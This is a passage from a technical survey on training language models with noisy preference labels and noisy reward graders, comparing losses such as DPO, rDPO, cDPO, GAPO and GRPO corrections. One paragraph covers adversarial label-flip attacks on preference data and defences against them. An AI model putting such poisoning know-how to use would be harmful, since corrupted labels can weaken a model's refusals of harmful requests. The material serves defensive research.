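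If the only label for the phone prompt is flipped, these margins favour the harmful answer. The refusal rate is then about 2% under DPO, less than one in 100,000 under rDPO, and at least 14% under cDPO. rDPO is unbiased only on average over possible flips, and a model that fits each pair separately doesn't average over them.

Real models lie between these cases because they share weights across prompts. Correct labels on similar prompts act somewhat like repeated labels for the phone prompt, so they counteract a flipped label there to some extent. Longer training and larger models make it easier to fit individual pairs, so rDPO depends more than the other losses on early stopping or some other limit on the margin.

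Labelling the same pair several times can restore a finite minimum to the rDPO loss. If a share $q$ of the labels mark the refusal as preferred, rDPO fits the corrected share $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, seven labels out of ten give a corrected share of 0.83 and a margin of 1.61. Nine out of ten give 1.17, which can't be a probability because it is above 1, and the margin again grows without limit.

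An overestimated flip rate causes the same problem even with unlimited data. If the true rate is 0.1 and the developer sets 0.2, the observed preference of 0.82 becomes a corrected preference of 1.03, and the fixed point disappears. Setting 0.1 when the true rate is 0.2 gives a margin of 1.39 instead of 2.20, so underestimating is the safer error. Estimates based on annotator agreement tend to be too high when annotators genuinely disagree.

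The factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ also makes training noisier. Each label pushes the margin up or down, and the gap between these two pushes is $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ times as large in rDPO as in DPO. The variance from the labels is therefore 2.8 times as large at $\varepsilon=0.2$ and 25 times as large at $\varepsilon=0.4$, so the noise floor rises unless the developer lowers the learning rate or uses larger batches. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that dropping the factor leaves the minimising policy unchanged and keeps the variance bounded when the policy's outputs are bounded. But dropping it shrinks the useful part of the gradient as much as the noise, so it works like a lower learning rate and doesn't make the labels more informative.

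The noisy-label loss avoids the runaway because it can't fall below $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$. It also gives little weight to labels that the policy strongly contradicts. At $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a margin of −4, a label has a gradient weight of 0.05, compared with 0.98 under DPO and 1.32 under rDPO. The noisy-label loss has the same gradient as RE-PO, from the previous section, with the reliability fixed at $1-\varepsilon$. Like RE-PO, it gives little weight to correct labels when the policy is confidently wrong.

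### What the theory guarantees

Chowdhury and colleagues bound the difference in expected reward between the optimal policy and the policy that rDPO finds. With high probability, it is at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{c\,\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $d$ the number of trained weights. The constant $c$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the margins that the policy can reach, and $\kappa$ grows when the reference policy's responses cover the relevant features poorly.

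The guarantee assumes that true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that labels flip at random at a known rate below one half. It also assumes a log-linear policy, meaning that training only reweights fixed features of the response, as if it changed just the last layer of a network. The reference policy's responses and the sampled pairs must both vary in every feature direction. The weights must stay within a fixed bound, which rules out the runaway margins. Without the log-linear assumption, the bound on the error in the weights contains a term that doesn't vanish however much data the developer collects.

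Under these assumptions, flips multiply the number of pairs needed for a given bound by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%. This factor describes how the bound scales, and the increase in labels needed for a particular pair can be larger. For the phone prompt with $p=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, estimating the preference to the same precision takes about six times as many labels as without flips, because flips also make the labels more evenly split.

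A guarantee for the uncorrected losses comes from Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* Their analysis covers DPO, IPO and SLiC. It assumes a finite number of training steps, during which the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value. The prompts form two clusters in the model's embedding space, one for each preferred answer, and a number $\gamma$ measures how tightly each cluster concentrates around its mean direction. Suppose the clusters point in sufficiently different directions and

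$$\varepsilon\le\frac12-O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

for $N$ training examples. Then, with high probability, the trained model misranks a new pair with probability at most

$$C\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right),$$

where $d$ is now the dimension of the embeddings and $C$ is a constant. With the 4,096 dimensions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the exponent is about −82 at $\gamma=0.5$ and −4 at $\gamma=0.1$. So when the clusters are tight and well separated, ordinary DPO can rank almost every new pair correctly even at a high flip rate. When they are loose, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as $1/\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2$.

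This result is consistent with the shrinkage derived above because it measures only whether the model ranks a pair correctly. A model can rank the phone prompt's pair correctly and still refuse 65% of the time instead of 86%.

Im and Li tested the prediction by fully fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on statements that do or do not match a given behaviour, with ten runs per setting and flip rates from 0 to 50%. The embeddings of matching and non-matching statements were less than a third as far apart for "desire to remove safety precautions" as for "willingness to make acausal trades" (roughly, deals between agents that cannot communicate), and accuracy began to fall at a lower flip rate. For both behaviours, an instruction-tuned version of the model separated the two groups of statements better and tolerated more flips, while a 3-billion-parameter model did worse on both measures. Two behaviours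 are too few to show that safety topics are generally harder to separate, but a developer can measure the separation before training. The theory doesn't cover online reinforcement learning or noise-aware losses such as rDPO.

### How much damage flips do in experiments

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early systematic test in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They treated an 11-billion-parameter reward model's preferences as correct, added controlled amounts of noise to them, and used the result to train a 770-million-parameter T5 model with DPO on summaries and helpful dialogue. They repeated each setting with five to ten seeds. Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points.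 Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it slightly worse at 50%.

The steep fall at high noise fits the sample-size factor above, which rises from 25 at a flip rate of 40% to 100 at 45%. A larger $\beta$ didn't reduce the damage and sometimes increased it. More dropout was clearly harmful.

Gao and colleagues compared uniform flips with two kinds of noise that affect close pairs more, and found no significant difference in harm at the same overall flip rate. The type of noise may still matter in other settings, because in all three designs the better response is more likely to win than lose every comparison.

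They also tried discarding pairs on which the reward model had low confidence. This helped against the two kinds of noise that concentrate on close pairs, even when it removed more than half of the data. It didn't help against uniform flips, which are just as common among high-confidence pairs. The filter used the same reward model that defined the correct labels, so developers should expect a smaller benefit in practice.

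To test rDPO, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large on 10,000 comparisons, with 40% of the labels flipped, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews from 0 to 1. After 1,000 steps, rDPO scored 0.99, as did DPO on clean data. DPO on the flipped labels scored 0.88, SLiC 0.90, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82.

These conditions suited rDPO unusually well. The experimenters knew the flip rate exactly. They labelled every pair by the classifier's score, so the clean labels had none of the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and larger margins were always better. With 16 pairs per step, training went through the data only 1.6 times, so the model had little chance to memorise individual flips.

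Their second test used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless conversations, where nobody knows the true flip rate. They tried four values for it and chose 0.1. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, training improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses by 51% under rDPO, 46% under DPO and 39% under cDPO, as judged by GPT-4. The low score for cDPO is expected, since its loss shrinks preferences twice. The win rate measures overall quality and doesn't show how the models handled harmful requests.

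Label smoothing worked better for training a separate reward model than it did in cDPO. On the film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, PPO scored 0.78 with an ordinary reward model, 0.87 with one trained with label smoothing and 0.94 with one trained on the unbiased loss. So the poor results of cDPO may not carry over to reward models.

### Soft labels

Several annotators can provide a soft label, the share $\hat p$ who prefer one response. The cDPO loss accepts such a share in place of $1-\varepsilon$ and then stops at $\sigma(m)=\hat p$, which is the right place if the share is accurate. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a different loss, GDPO, which scales the margin instead:

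$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GDPO}}=-\log\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)\,m\big).$$

A tie gives a factor of zero, so the pair has no effect on training. Under cDPO, a tie instead pulls the margin back to zero if the policy has come to prefer one response.

The paper's case against cDPO rests partly on a toy problem with 100 possible actions, whose data contain a large cluster of low-reward actions. cDPO's policy is most likely to choose an action from that cluster, whereas DPO and GDPO favour high-reward actions. But cDPO estimated the preferences accurately. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective stays near the common actions, so the example is more an argument against that objective than against cDPO as a way to handle noise. The paper also reports better language-model responses with GDPO, especially when most labels indicate only moderate confidence. Those soft labels came from another language model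 rather than from groups of people.

### Losses that don't need the flip rate

A developer who can't estimate the flip rate might instead look for signs that a pair is unreliable. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, do this with a method called GAPO:

1. Compute the margin of each pair as the difference in average log-probability per token, with no reference policy.
2. Shift the model's weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the average margin of the batch.
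3. Measure how much each pair's margin falls under this shift.
4. Restore the weights and train on all pairs, with less weight on those whose margins fell most.

The extra computation roughly doubles the time per step. Cho and colleagues tested GAPO with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the helpful-and-harmless data. They flipped labels either at random or according to response length, and the length-based flips made the labels favour shorter responses. They compared GAPO with DPO and with Dr. DPO, an earlier loss designed for noisy labels. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly.

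| Flip rate | DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, flips by length | GAPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

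Flipping 10% of the labels lowers DPO's score by one point when the flips are random and by nearly twelve when they depend on length. Dr. DPO handles random flips well, but when 20% or more of the labels have length-dependent flips, it ranks more pairs wrongly than correctly. GAPO degrades more gradually, but it still loses almost 15 points at 40% flips, where it only matches DPO.

Most of GAPO's lead under random flips is already there without them. It beats DPO by 3.5 points with no added flips and by 2.8 points at 40%. The pattern is the same on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, where 20% random flips reduced GAPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.7% to 27.8%. The rate for SimPO, another loss without a reference policy, fell from 32.1% to 25.1%. GAPO scored higher in both conditions, but its win rate fell slightly more. It also beat Dr. DPO by only 0.4 points, less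 than the variation between GAPO's own seeds in runs without added flips.

GAPO's protection is limited because its weights only partly separate flipped pairs from correctly labeled ones. With 20% random flips, 30% of the pairs in its lowest-weighted fifth had flipped labels, compared with 17% in the highest-weighted fifth, so 70% of the pairs that GAPO discounts most had correct labels. Cho and colleagues didn't test rDPO. The R-DPO in their tables is an unrelated correction for length.

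### Flips that depend on the example or on an attacker

The flip rate can vary somewhat between examples without changing the order. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, close pairs had more flips than clear ones, but both rates were well below one half. Length-dependent flips are worse because their rate can exceed one half on one kind of pair while the average stays low.

A loss with a single flip rate can make such cases worse. On the phone prompt, where the local flip rate was 60%, the observed preference was 0.42. An rDPO loss set to the average rate of 20% lowers this to 0.37, and the refusal rate falls to 28% instead of 33%. If the developer knew the local rate, the same formula would recover the true preference of 0.9.

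The labels alone aren't enough to determine that rate. An observed preference of 0.42 could come from a true preference of 0.9 with 60% flips, or from annotators who slightly prefer the harmful answer and make no mistakes. Distinguishing between these cases requires outside information. Xu and colleagues use features relevant to how people annotate. Their model separates what the annotator intended from the external factors that flip the label, and it estimates a flip probability for each example during policy training. The features limit how good the result can be, because a bias they don't capture would look like a real preference.

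An attacker who can change some labels will choose the most damaging ones, so guarantees that assume random flips no longer apply. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study defences that need to know only an upper limit on the number of changed labels. The defences remove or down-weight the pairs whose labels could most affect training, without trying to identify which labels the attacker changed. For log-linear policies whose weights stay in a bounded region, Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained policy can end up from the one ordinary DPO would learn from clean data. The most influential pairs are often informative, and removing them biases training even if every label is correct.

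### Matching the loss to what the developer knows

If flips seem rare and unrelated to content, plain DPO with early stopping is a reasonable choice. At a flip rate of 10%, a margin of 2.20 falls to 1.52, and a somewhat smaller $\beta$ can recover part of that drop.

If the flip rate is uniform and well estimated, rDPO can recover the strength of the preferences as well as their order. The developer should set the rate at the low end of the estimated range and stop training before the margins grow uncontrollably. The noisy-label loss is a more cautious option, provided that the starting policy already ranks most pairs correctly.

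If each pair has several votes, the developer can correct the share of votes with the same formula, cap it at 0.95, for example, and use the result as a soft label in the cDPO loss. The loss for each pair then reaches its minimum at a finite margin, which is at most 2.94 with that cap. If each pair has only one label and the developer has only a rough estimate of the flip rate, cDPO still keeps the optimal margin finite, but the preferences it learns will be too weak. It suits a developer who is more worried about the policy memorising a few bad labels than about it learning weak preferences.

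When the flip rate depends on length, topic or annotator, no single $\varepsilon$ is right. The developer needs enough trusted labels for the affected kind of pair to tell whether the flip rate among those pairs is above one half. If it is, relabelling them is safer than using any of these losses.

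## Reinforcement learning with a noisy grader: slower learning or the wrong result

In reinforcement learning, a grader's mistakes may be independent from one response to the next, or the grader may make the same mistake every time it scores a response to a particular prompt. Rad and colleagues argue that if the grader is better than chance, independent mistakes only slow training. Repeated mistakes can make training settle on a wrong answer.

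### Deriving the noise equation

Take one prompt with a good and a bad response, such as the refusal and the harmful answer on the phone prompt, and let $p$ be the probability of the bad one. The model stores this probability as a log-odds value $z$, so $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A policy-gradient step changes $z$ by the average of each response's advantage times the rate at which its log-probability changes with $z$. That rate is $1-p$ for the bad response and $-p$ for the good one. If $A_{\text{good}}$ and $A_{\text{bad}}$ are the average advantages, then

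$$\frac{dz}{dt}=\eta\big[p(1-p)A_{\text{bad}}-(1-p)p\,A_{\text{good}}\big]=-\eta\,p(1-p)\,(A_{\text{good}}-A_{\text{bad}}).$$

Since $p$ changes with $z$ at the rate $p(1-p)$,

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2\,(A_{\text{good}}-A_{\text{bad}}).$$

The grader affects only the last factor. Suppose it accepts good responses at rate $a_g$ and bad ones at rate $a_b$, so that $J=a_g-a_b$. GRPO subtracts the average reward from both, which leaves the gap between them unchanged, and then divides by the standard deviation. The overall pass rate is $q=a_g-Jp$, so the standard deviation is $\sigma(p)=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, the advantage gap is $J/\sigma(p)$, and

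$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

This is the equation from the first section. Every factor except $J$ is positive for $p$ between 0 and 1, so the sign of $J$ alone determines whether bad responses die out, take over or have no average tendency to change. If the policy never produces a good response, $p$ stays at 1 whatever the grader does.

The derivation assumes small steps and very large groups. Rad and colleagues show that clipping has no first-order effect under these conditions. They also extend the equation to several good and several bad responses, which adds a positive factor that changes how fast the policy moves but not its direction. When $J$ is positive, the good response that starts out most likely crowds out the other good ones, so the policy loses variety even with a perfect grader. When $J$ is negative, one bad response crowds out the rest.

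### How much noise slows training

With a perfect grader, $J=1$ and $\sigma(p)=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the speed under noise by the speed under a perfect grader, at the same $p$, gives

$$\text{speed ratio}=\frac{J\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma(p)}.$$

This is also the correlation between the noisy grades and the correct ones, so it can't exceed 1. Rad and colleagues give the ratio as proportional to $1/J$, which would mean that noise speeds up training. The formula appears to be inverted, because they also write that $J=0.5$ roughly doubles the number of steps.

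If a grader makes each type of error 25% of the time, so $J=0.5$, training takes twice as long only in the middle of the run. Compared with a perfect grader, training runs at half speed when half of the responses are bad, but at quarter speed when 5% are bad. On the phone prompt, going from 40% to 95% refusals takes 2.7 times as many steps as with a perfect grader, and going from 40% to 99% takes almost five times as many.

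The extra slowdown comes from dividing by the standard deviation. When bad responses are rare, a perfect grader gives almost every response the same grade, so the standard deviation is small and the division amplifies the few failures. A grader that also rejects some good responses keeps the standard deviation high, and the amplification disappears. If the false negative rate $\delta$ is above zero, then late in training

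$$p\approx\frac{\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}}{\eta J\,t},$$

whereas without false negatives $p\approx 4/(\eta^2 J\,t^2)$, which falls much faster.

### What a KL penalty changes

Rad and colleagues add a KL penalty that pulls $p$ back toward its value under the reference policy, $p_{\text{ref}}$. With $z$ again the log-odds of a bad response and $z_{\text{ref}}$ its value under the reference policy, the equation becomes

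$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2-\beta\,p(1-p)\,(z-z_{\text{ref}}).$$

The learning rate multiplies only the first term, so $\beta$ here stands for the usual KL coefficient times the learning rate. Setting the right-hand side to zero and dividing by $p(1-p)$ gives the condition for a fixed point between 0 and 1:

$$\beta\,(z-z_{\text{ref}})=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p(1-p).$$

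The left side is zero at $p_{\text{ref}}$ and grows without limit, in opposite directions, as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The right side shrinks to zero at both ends. The two sides are therefore equal at a point between $p_{\text{ref}}$ and the end the reward favours. That point is below $p_{\text{ref}}$ when $J$ is positive, above it when $J$ is negative, and at $p_{\text{ref}}$ when $J$ is zero.

With the penalty, noise changes the result of training as well as its speed. On the phone prompt with $\beta=0.1\,\eta$, the policy ends at 92% refusals with a perfect grader, 84% with a grader that accepts 80% of refusals and 10% of harmful answers, and 70% with a grader whose error rates are both 35% ($J=0.3$). An uninformative grader leaves the refusal rate at its original 40%, and a grader with $J=-0.1$ lowers it to about 30%. These figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than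 to its size, because an ordinary gradient step on the penalty would contain a second factor of $p(1-p)$.

The equation can have more than one such fixed point, although Rad and colleagues state that there is always exactly one. It has one on the phone prompt, but it can have three when the grader is perfect, the penalty is weak and the reference policy fails more than 99% of the time. Training that starts at the reference policy then stops at the nearest fixed point, and the policy barely improves.

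### A test on coding tasks

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. They graded each response with unit tests, then randomly flipped grades at the chosen error rates. They ran each setting with five seeds and 1,410 training steps. The table gives the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on the first attempt (pass@1).

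| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | pass@1 | Change | Predicted starting speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 | −0.08 |

The last column, which isn't in the paper, comes from repeating the derivation for groups of eight instead of very large groups, at the starting accuracy of 12.8%, and treating all problems as equally hard. For graders with positive $J$, the predicted speeds are in the same order as the gains and roughly proportional to them.

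The collapse at $J=-0.1$ is much faster than the equation predicts. The model lost 12.6 points, and the predicted loss was less than one. Rad and colleagues suggest that the model may have begun writing responses over the length limit. Their software gives such responses a reward of zero, which would add false negatives and lower $J$ further.

The experiment supports the claim about direction, but it is too short to show that noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy. Accuracy was still rising in the runs with positive $J$, and the final scores were up to six points apart. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell where the curves would end. *VIMPO* (Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an alternative to GRPO, has a similar limitation. Both methods did worse with 25% of rewards flipped, but the paper compares noisy runs after 200 steps with clean runs after full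 training.

Rad and colleagues also misread the gap between the two runs at $J=0.3$. They take it as support for their late-training rates, but by those rates the run without false negatives should have scored higher, and it scored lower. The early part of training explains the gap better. Under the equation, for a given pair of error rates, false positives do more harm than false negatives while more than half of the responses are bad, and less harm after that. The model here was failing about 87% of the time. The gap is only about eight problems out of 594, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

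### Wrong answer keys

Several papers from 2025 reported that reinforcement learning tolerates very bad labels. *Spurious Rewards* trained a model on maths problems whose answer keys were supposedly all wrong, and its accuracy came within 5% of a model trained on correct keys. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) checked 20 of those answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the original key listed only one. In other cases, the software had failed to recognise the same answer in a different format.

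They then cleaned the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed the valid answers to each problem, and a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge compared them with the supposedly wrong answer in the dataset. Zhu and Kang inspected 100 of the judge's final decisions by hand and found no errors, which puts its error rate below about 3%. The process removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems paired with wrong answers.

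Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on this set with GRPO. Compared with training on correct answers, accuracy was 9 points lower on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on competition problems. Rewarding any response that put its final answer in a box gave about the same result. When only 10% of the answers were wrong, accuracy still fell by 1.5 points.

The training reward did not reveal the problem. It was 149% higher with wrong answers than with correct ones, because the wrong answers came from the starting model and were easy for it to reproduce. Policy entropy, which measures how varied a model's outputs are, fell faster with wrong answers and was 9% lower on average, as the policy put more probability on its own mistakes.

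The model trained on wrong answers did slightly better than the starting model with a single attempt per problem, but scored up to 6.1 points lower with several attempts. Across noise levels, responses were 5% to 24% shorter than after clean training. On AIME, a set of competition problems, their average length fell from 1,343 tokens to 932.

Random answer keys were even worse. When Zhu and Kang replaced each answer with a random whole number between 1 and 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model's. A response then earns a reward only if it happens to match the random number. If one response in a group of 16 does, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.9, so training probably reinforces whatever kind of guess produced the match.

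Real annotation errors also reduced accuracy. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into SQL database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. They trained five models on the original and corrected versions. The models included DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are newer and much larger than the model in the maths tests. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the original examples. The test set had been corrected separately, so errors in the test questions are unlikely to explain the difference.

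Finally, Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO on maths problems with half the answers wrong. Besides Dr. GRPO, they tested DAPO, which discards groups in which every response gets the same grade and loosens the upper clipping limit, and TIS, which corrects for differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. The other two were SAPO, which makes clipping adaptive, and PGFC, which corrects for known grader errors. None of the five beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on all the benchmarks, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training. This included PGFC, even though they gave it the true noise rate.

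### Why random flips and wrong keys have different effects

Neither Rad and colleagues nor Zhu and Kang compare the two kinds of error directly, but the equation can reconcile most of their results. If a grader flips 20% of its grades at random, it accepts 80% of good responses and 20% of bad ones. $J$ is then 0.6 on every prompt, so training moves the model toward good responses on all of them.

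Now suppose the grader makes no random errors but has the wrong answer key for 20% of the prompts. On the other 80%, $J=1$. On prompts with a wrong key, it rejects every correct response and accepts the wrong ones that match the key. If half of the wrong responses match, $J=-0.5$ on those prompts. Without a KL penalty, the model eventually learns to answer 80% of the prompts correctly and to give the key's wrong answer on the rest.

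An audit that pools the prompts would hide this. If the model is equally accurate on all of them, the grader with wrong keys accepts 80% of good responses and 10% of bad ones overall. Its pooled $J$ is then 0.7, which looks better than the 0.6 of the grader with random flips.

When the policy answers correctly half the time, it learns the wrong answer from a wrong key about as fast as it would learn the right one from randomly flipped grades. At that accuracy, $J/\sigma(p)$ is 1.20 on every prompt with random flips and −1.15 on a prompt with a wrong key.

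More sampling helps only with random flips. Over three passes through the data with groups of 16, the grader scores 48 responses to each prompt. Random flips partly cancel over these 48 grades, but a wrong answer key produces the same error every time. The phone prompt could also be graded wrong every time if the grader's rubric listed working instructions as the helpful answer.

The equation describes a single prompt and can't predict the exact loss on new problems. If every key is wrong, it predicts that accuracy on the training problems will fall toward zero. Zhu and Kang's model still scored slightly above its starting point when given one attempt at each new problem. The rewarded responses may have helped because they had the right format, even though they were wrong. That would explain why boxed-answer rewards worked about as well.

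### Correcting the reward

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (the source of PGFC) proposes two ways to correct for a grader's errors. Let $\rho_0$ be the false positive rate, $\rho_1$ the false negative rate and $\tilde R$ the observed grade, 1 or 0. The backward correction replaces the grade with

$$\hat R=\frac{\tilde R-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}.$$

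With $\rho_0=0.1$ and $\rho_1=0.2$, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. A good response passes 80% of the time, so its average corrected reward is $0.8\times1.29-0.2\times0.14=1$. A bad response passes 10% of the time, so its average is $0.1\times1.29-0.9\times0.14=0$. These averages equal the rewards a perfect grader would give. The correction divides by $J$, which is small for a weak grader, so the corrected rewards become very noisy. rDPO has the same trade-off.

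The forward correction, PGFC, needs only the false negative rate, $\rho_1$. It gives a passing response the weight $\rho_1$ (here 0.2) and a failing one the weight $\rho_1-1$ (here −0.8). The average weight is $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$ for good responses and $0.1\times0.2-0.9\times0.8=-0.7$ for bad ones. Training therefore lowers the probability of bad responses, which raises the probability of good ones. The average update is $J$ times the clean one.

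Both corrections assume that the error rates depend only on whether a response is correct, and that $J$ is positive. Under these assumptions, the average update of a plain policy gradient points in the right direction even without correction. The forward weights are the grade minus the constant $1-\rho_1$, and subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update. The backward correction also multiplies the reward by $1/J$. This scaling can matter when there is a KL penalty, because it restores the intended balance between reward and penalty.

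Ordinary GRPO standardises rewards, which cancels any shift or positive rescaling of a pass/fail reward, so neither correction would have any effect if the developer applied it before that step. The paper therefore skips standardisation and uses the corrected values directly in the GRPO loss. Some of the reported gains may come from that change rather than from removing noise.

A developer also has to estimate the error rates. The paper's main checker compares final answers by fixed rules, and such checkers often reject correct answers written in an unexpected format. The method sends a random sample of rejected answers to a small language model. It uses the share that the model accepts to estimate how many correct answers the checker is rejecting, and updates this estimate during training. It treats every answer that the checker accepts as correct.

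Averaged over six maths benchmarks, the forward correction with this estimate beat uncorrected rule-based grading by 1.4 to 2.4 points for each of four models. Using the language model as the only grader was worse than the rules for all four, and left a 3-billion-parameter Llama model below its starting accuracy. Wrong error rates barely affected the forward correction, but the backward correction lost accuracy when the rates were too high.

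In another test, the false negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, and the false positive rate was 20% for all. Without correction, average accuracy fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. The two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. The fall without correction seems inconsistent with Rad and colleagues' equation, since $J$ was at least 0.35 for every format. Grader error rates that vary by format may therefore lower accuracy even when the grader is better than chance on every format.

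None of these tests used wrong answer keys for whole prompts, which may be why Zhu and Kang found no consistent benefit from PGFC. On a prompt with a wrong key, the average update points toward the wrong answer, and subtracting a constant doesn't reverse its direction.

### Why results differ between models

Many claims that rewards hardly matter come from experiments on Qwen models trained on maths. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths and logic tasks. They trained each model with correct rewards, random rewards, rewards for wrong answers, and rewards for format alone. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH-500, on "Operation" puzzles from a benchmark that depends little on prior knowledge, and on BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks.

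| Model and task | Start | Correct | Random | Wrong answers | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 55.3 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 31.5 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 37.2 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| Qwen, BBH | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| Llama, BBH | 38.6 | 49.1 | 32.1 | 30.2 | 36.4 |

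Correct rewards were best in every row. On maths, random rewards helped Qwen and hurt Llama, but they helped both models on the Operation puzzles and hurt both on BBH, so the model family alone can't explain the results. Wu and colleagues argue that bad rewards help when a model can already find the right answer within several attempts, even if it often fails on the first. On MATH-500, format rewards gave Qwen nearly the same gain as random ones, so most of that gain didn't require information about which answers were correct.

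Another possible explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, it reproduced the rest exactly for 21% of the MATH-500 problems. But neither model could complete any of the Operation puzzles this way, and random rewards still helped on them. Memorised test problems may add to the effect on maths but aren't necessary for it.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong one on a chosen share of prompts. Qwen models kept most of their gains on maths and science with up to 70% of the answer keys wrong. Llama models on the same subjects, and a Qwen model on graph problems, got worse once half the keys were wrong.

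These results seem more encouraging than those of Zhu and Kang, who measured a loss at just 10% noise. Part of the difference may come from the data, since Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved in some but not all of 16 attempts. Some of the replacement answers may also have been correct. If 16.4% of them were correct, as in the dataset that Zhu and Kang cleaned, a nominal error rate of 70% would really be 59%.

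Rahman and colleagues found that Llama's training reward on maths hardly changed with the error rate, so it fits wrong answers about as easily as correct ones. When trained on only eight maths problems, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also learned its training answers sooner than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with the reward levelling off after 55 steps rather than 302. Llama's responses were more varied, but its reasoning often didn't support its final answer, even when that answer was correct. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation.

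To test whether earlier training explains the difference, they trained a Llama base model on another 52 billion tokens of maths text and then on 43,500 worked solutions with explicit reasoning. After reinforcement learning with 70% of the answer keys wrong, this model did better on new problems, but a model trained on the worked solutions without the extra maths text did not. A model's tolerance for wrong keys therefore depends at least partly on what it learned before reinforcement learning.

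In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found similar differences between checkpoints of a single model, the open 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. They created new arithmetic problems so that the model couldn't have memorised the answers. After its main pretraining stage, the model solved 2.5% of them. Reinforcement learning with correct rewards raised this by 79.5 percentage points on average, and coin-toss rewards raised it by 4.3. After another 5 billion tokens of more specialised training, the model solved 13.5% before reinforcement learning, and coin-toss rewards added 26.8 points.

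The quality of the sampled responses doesn't fully explain the difference. When Mao and colleagues trained both checkpoints on identical responses with identical random rewards, the later checkpoint still gained more. With responses from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier one gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With responses from the later checkpoint, the average gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points.

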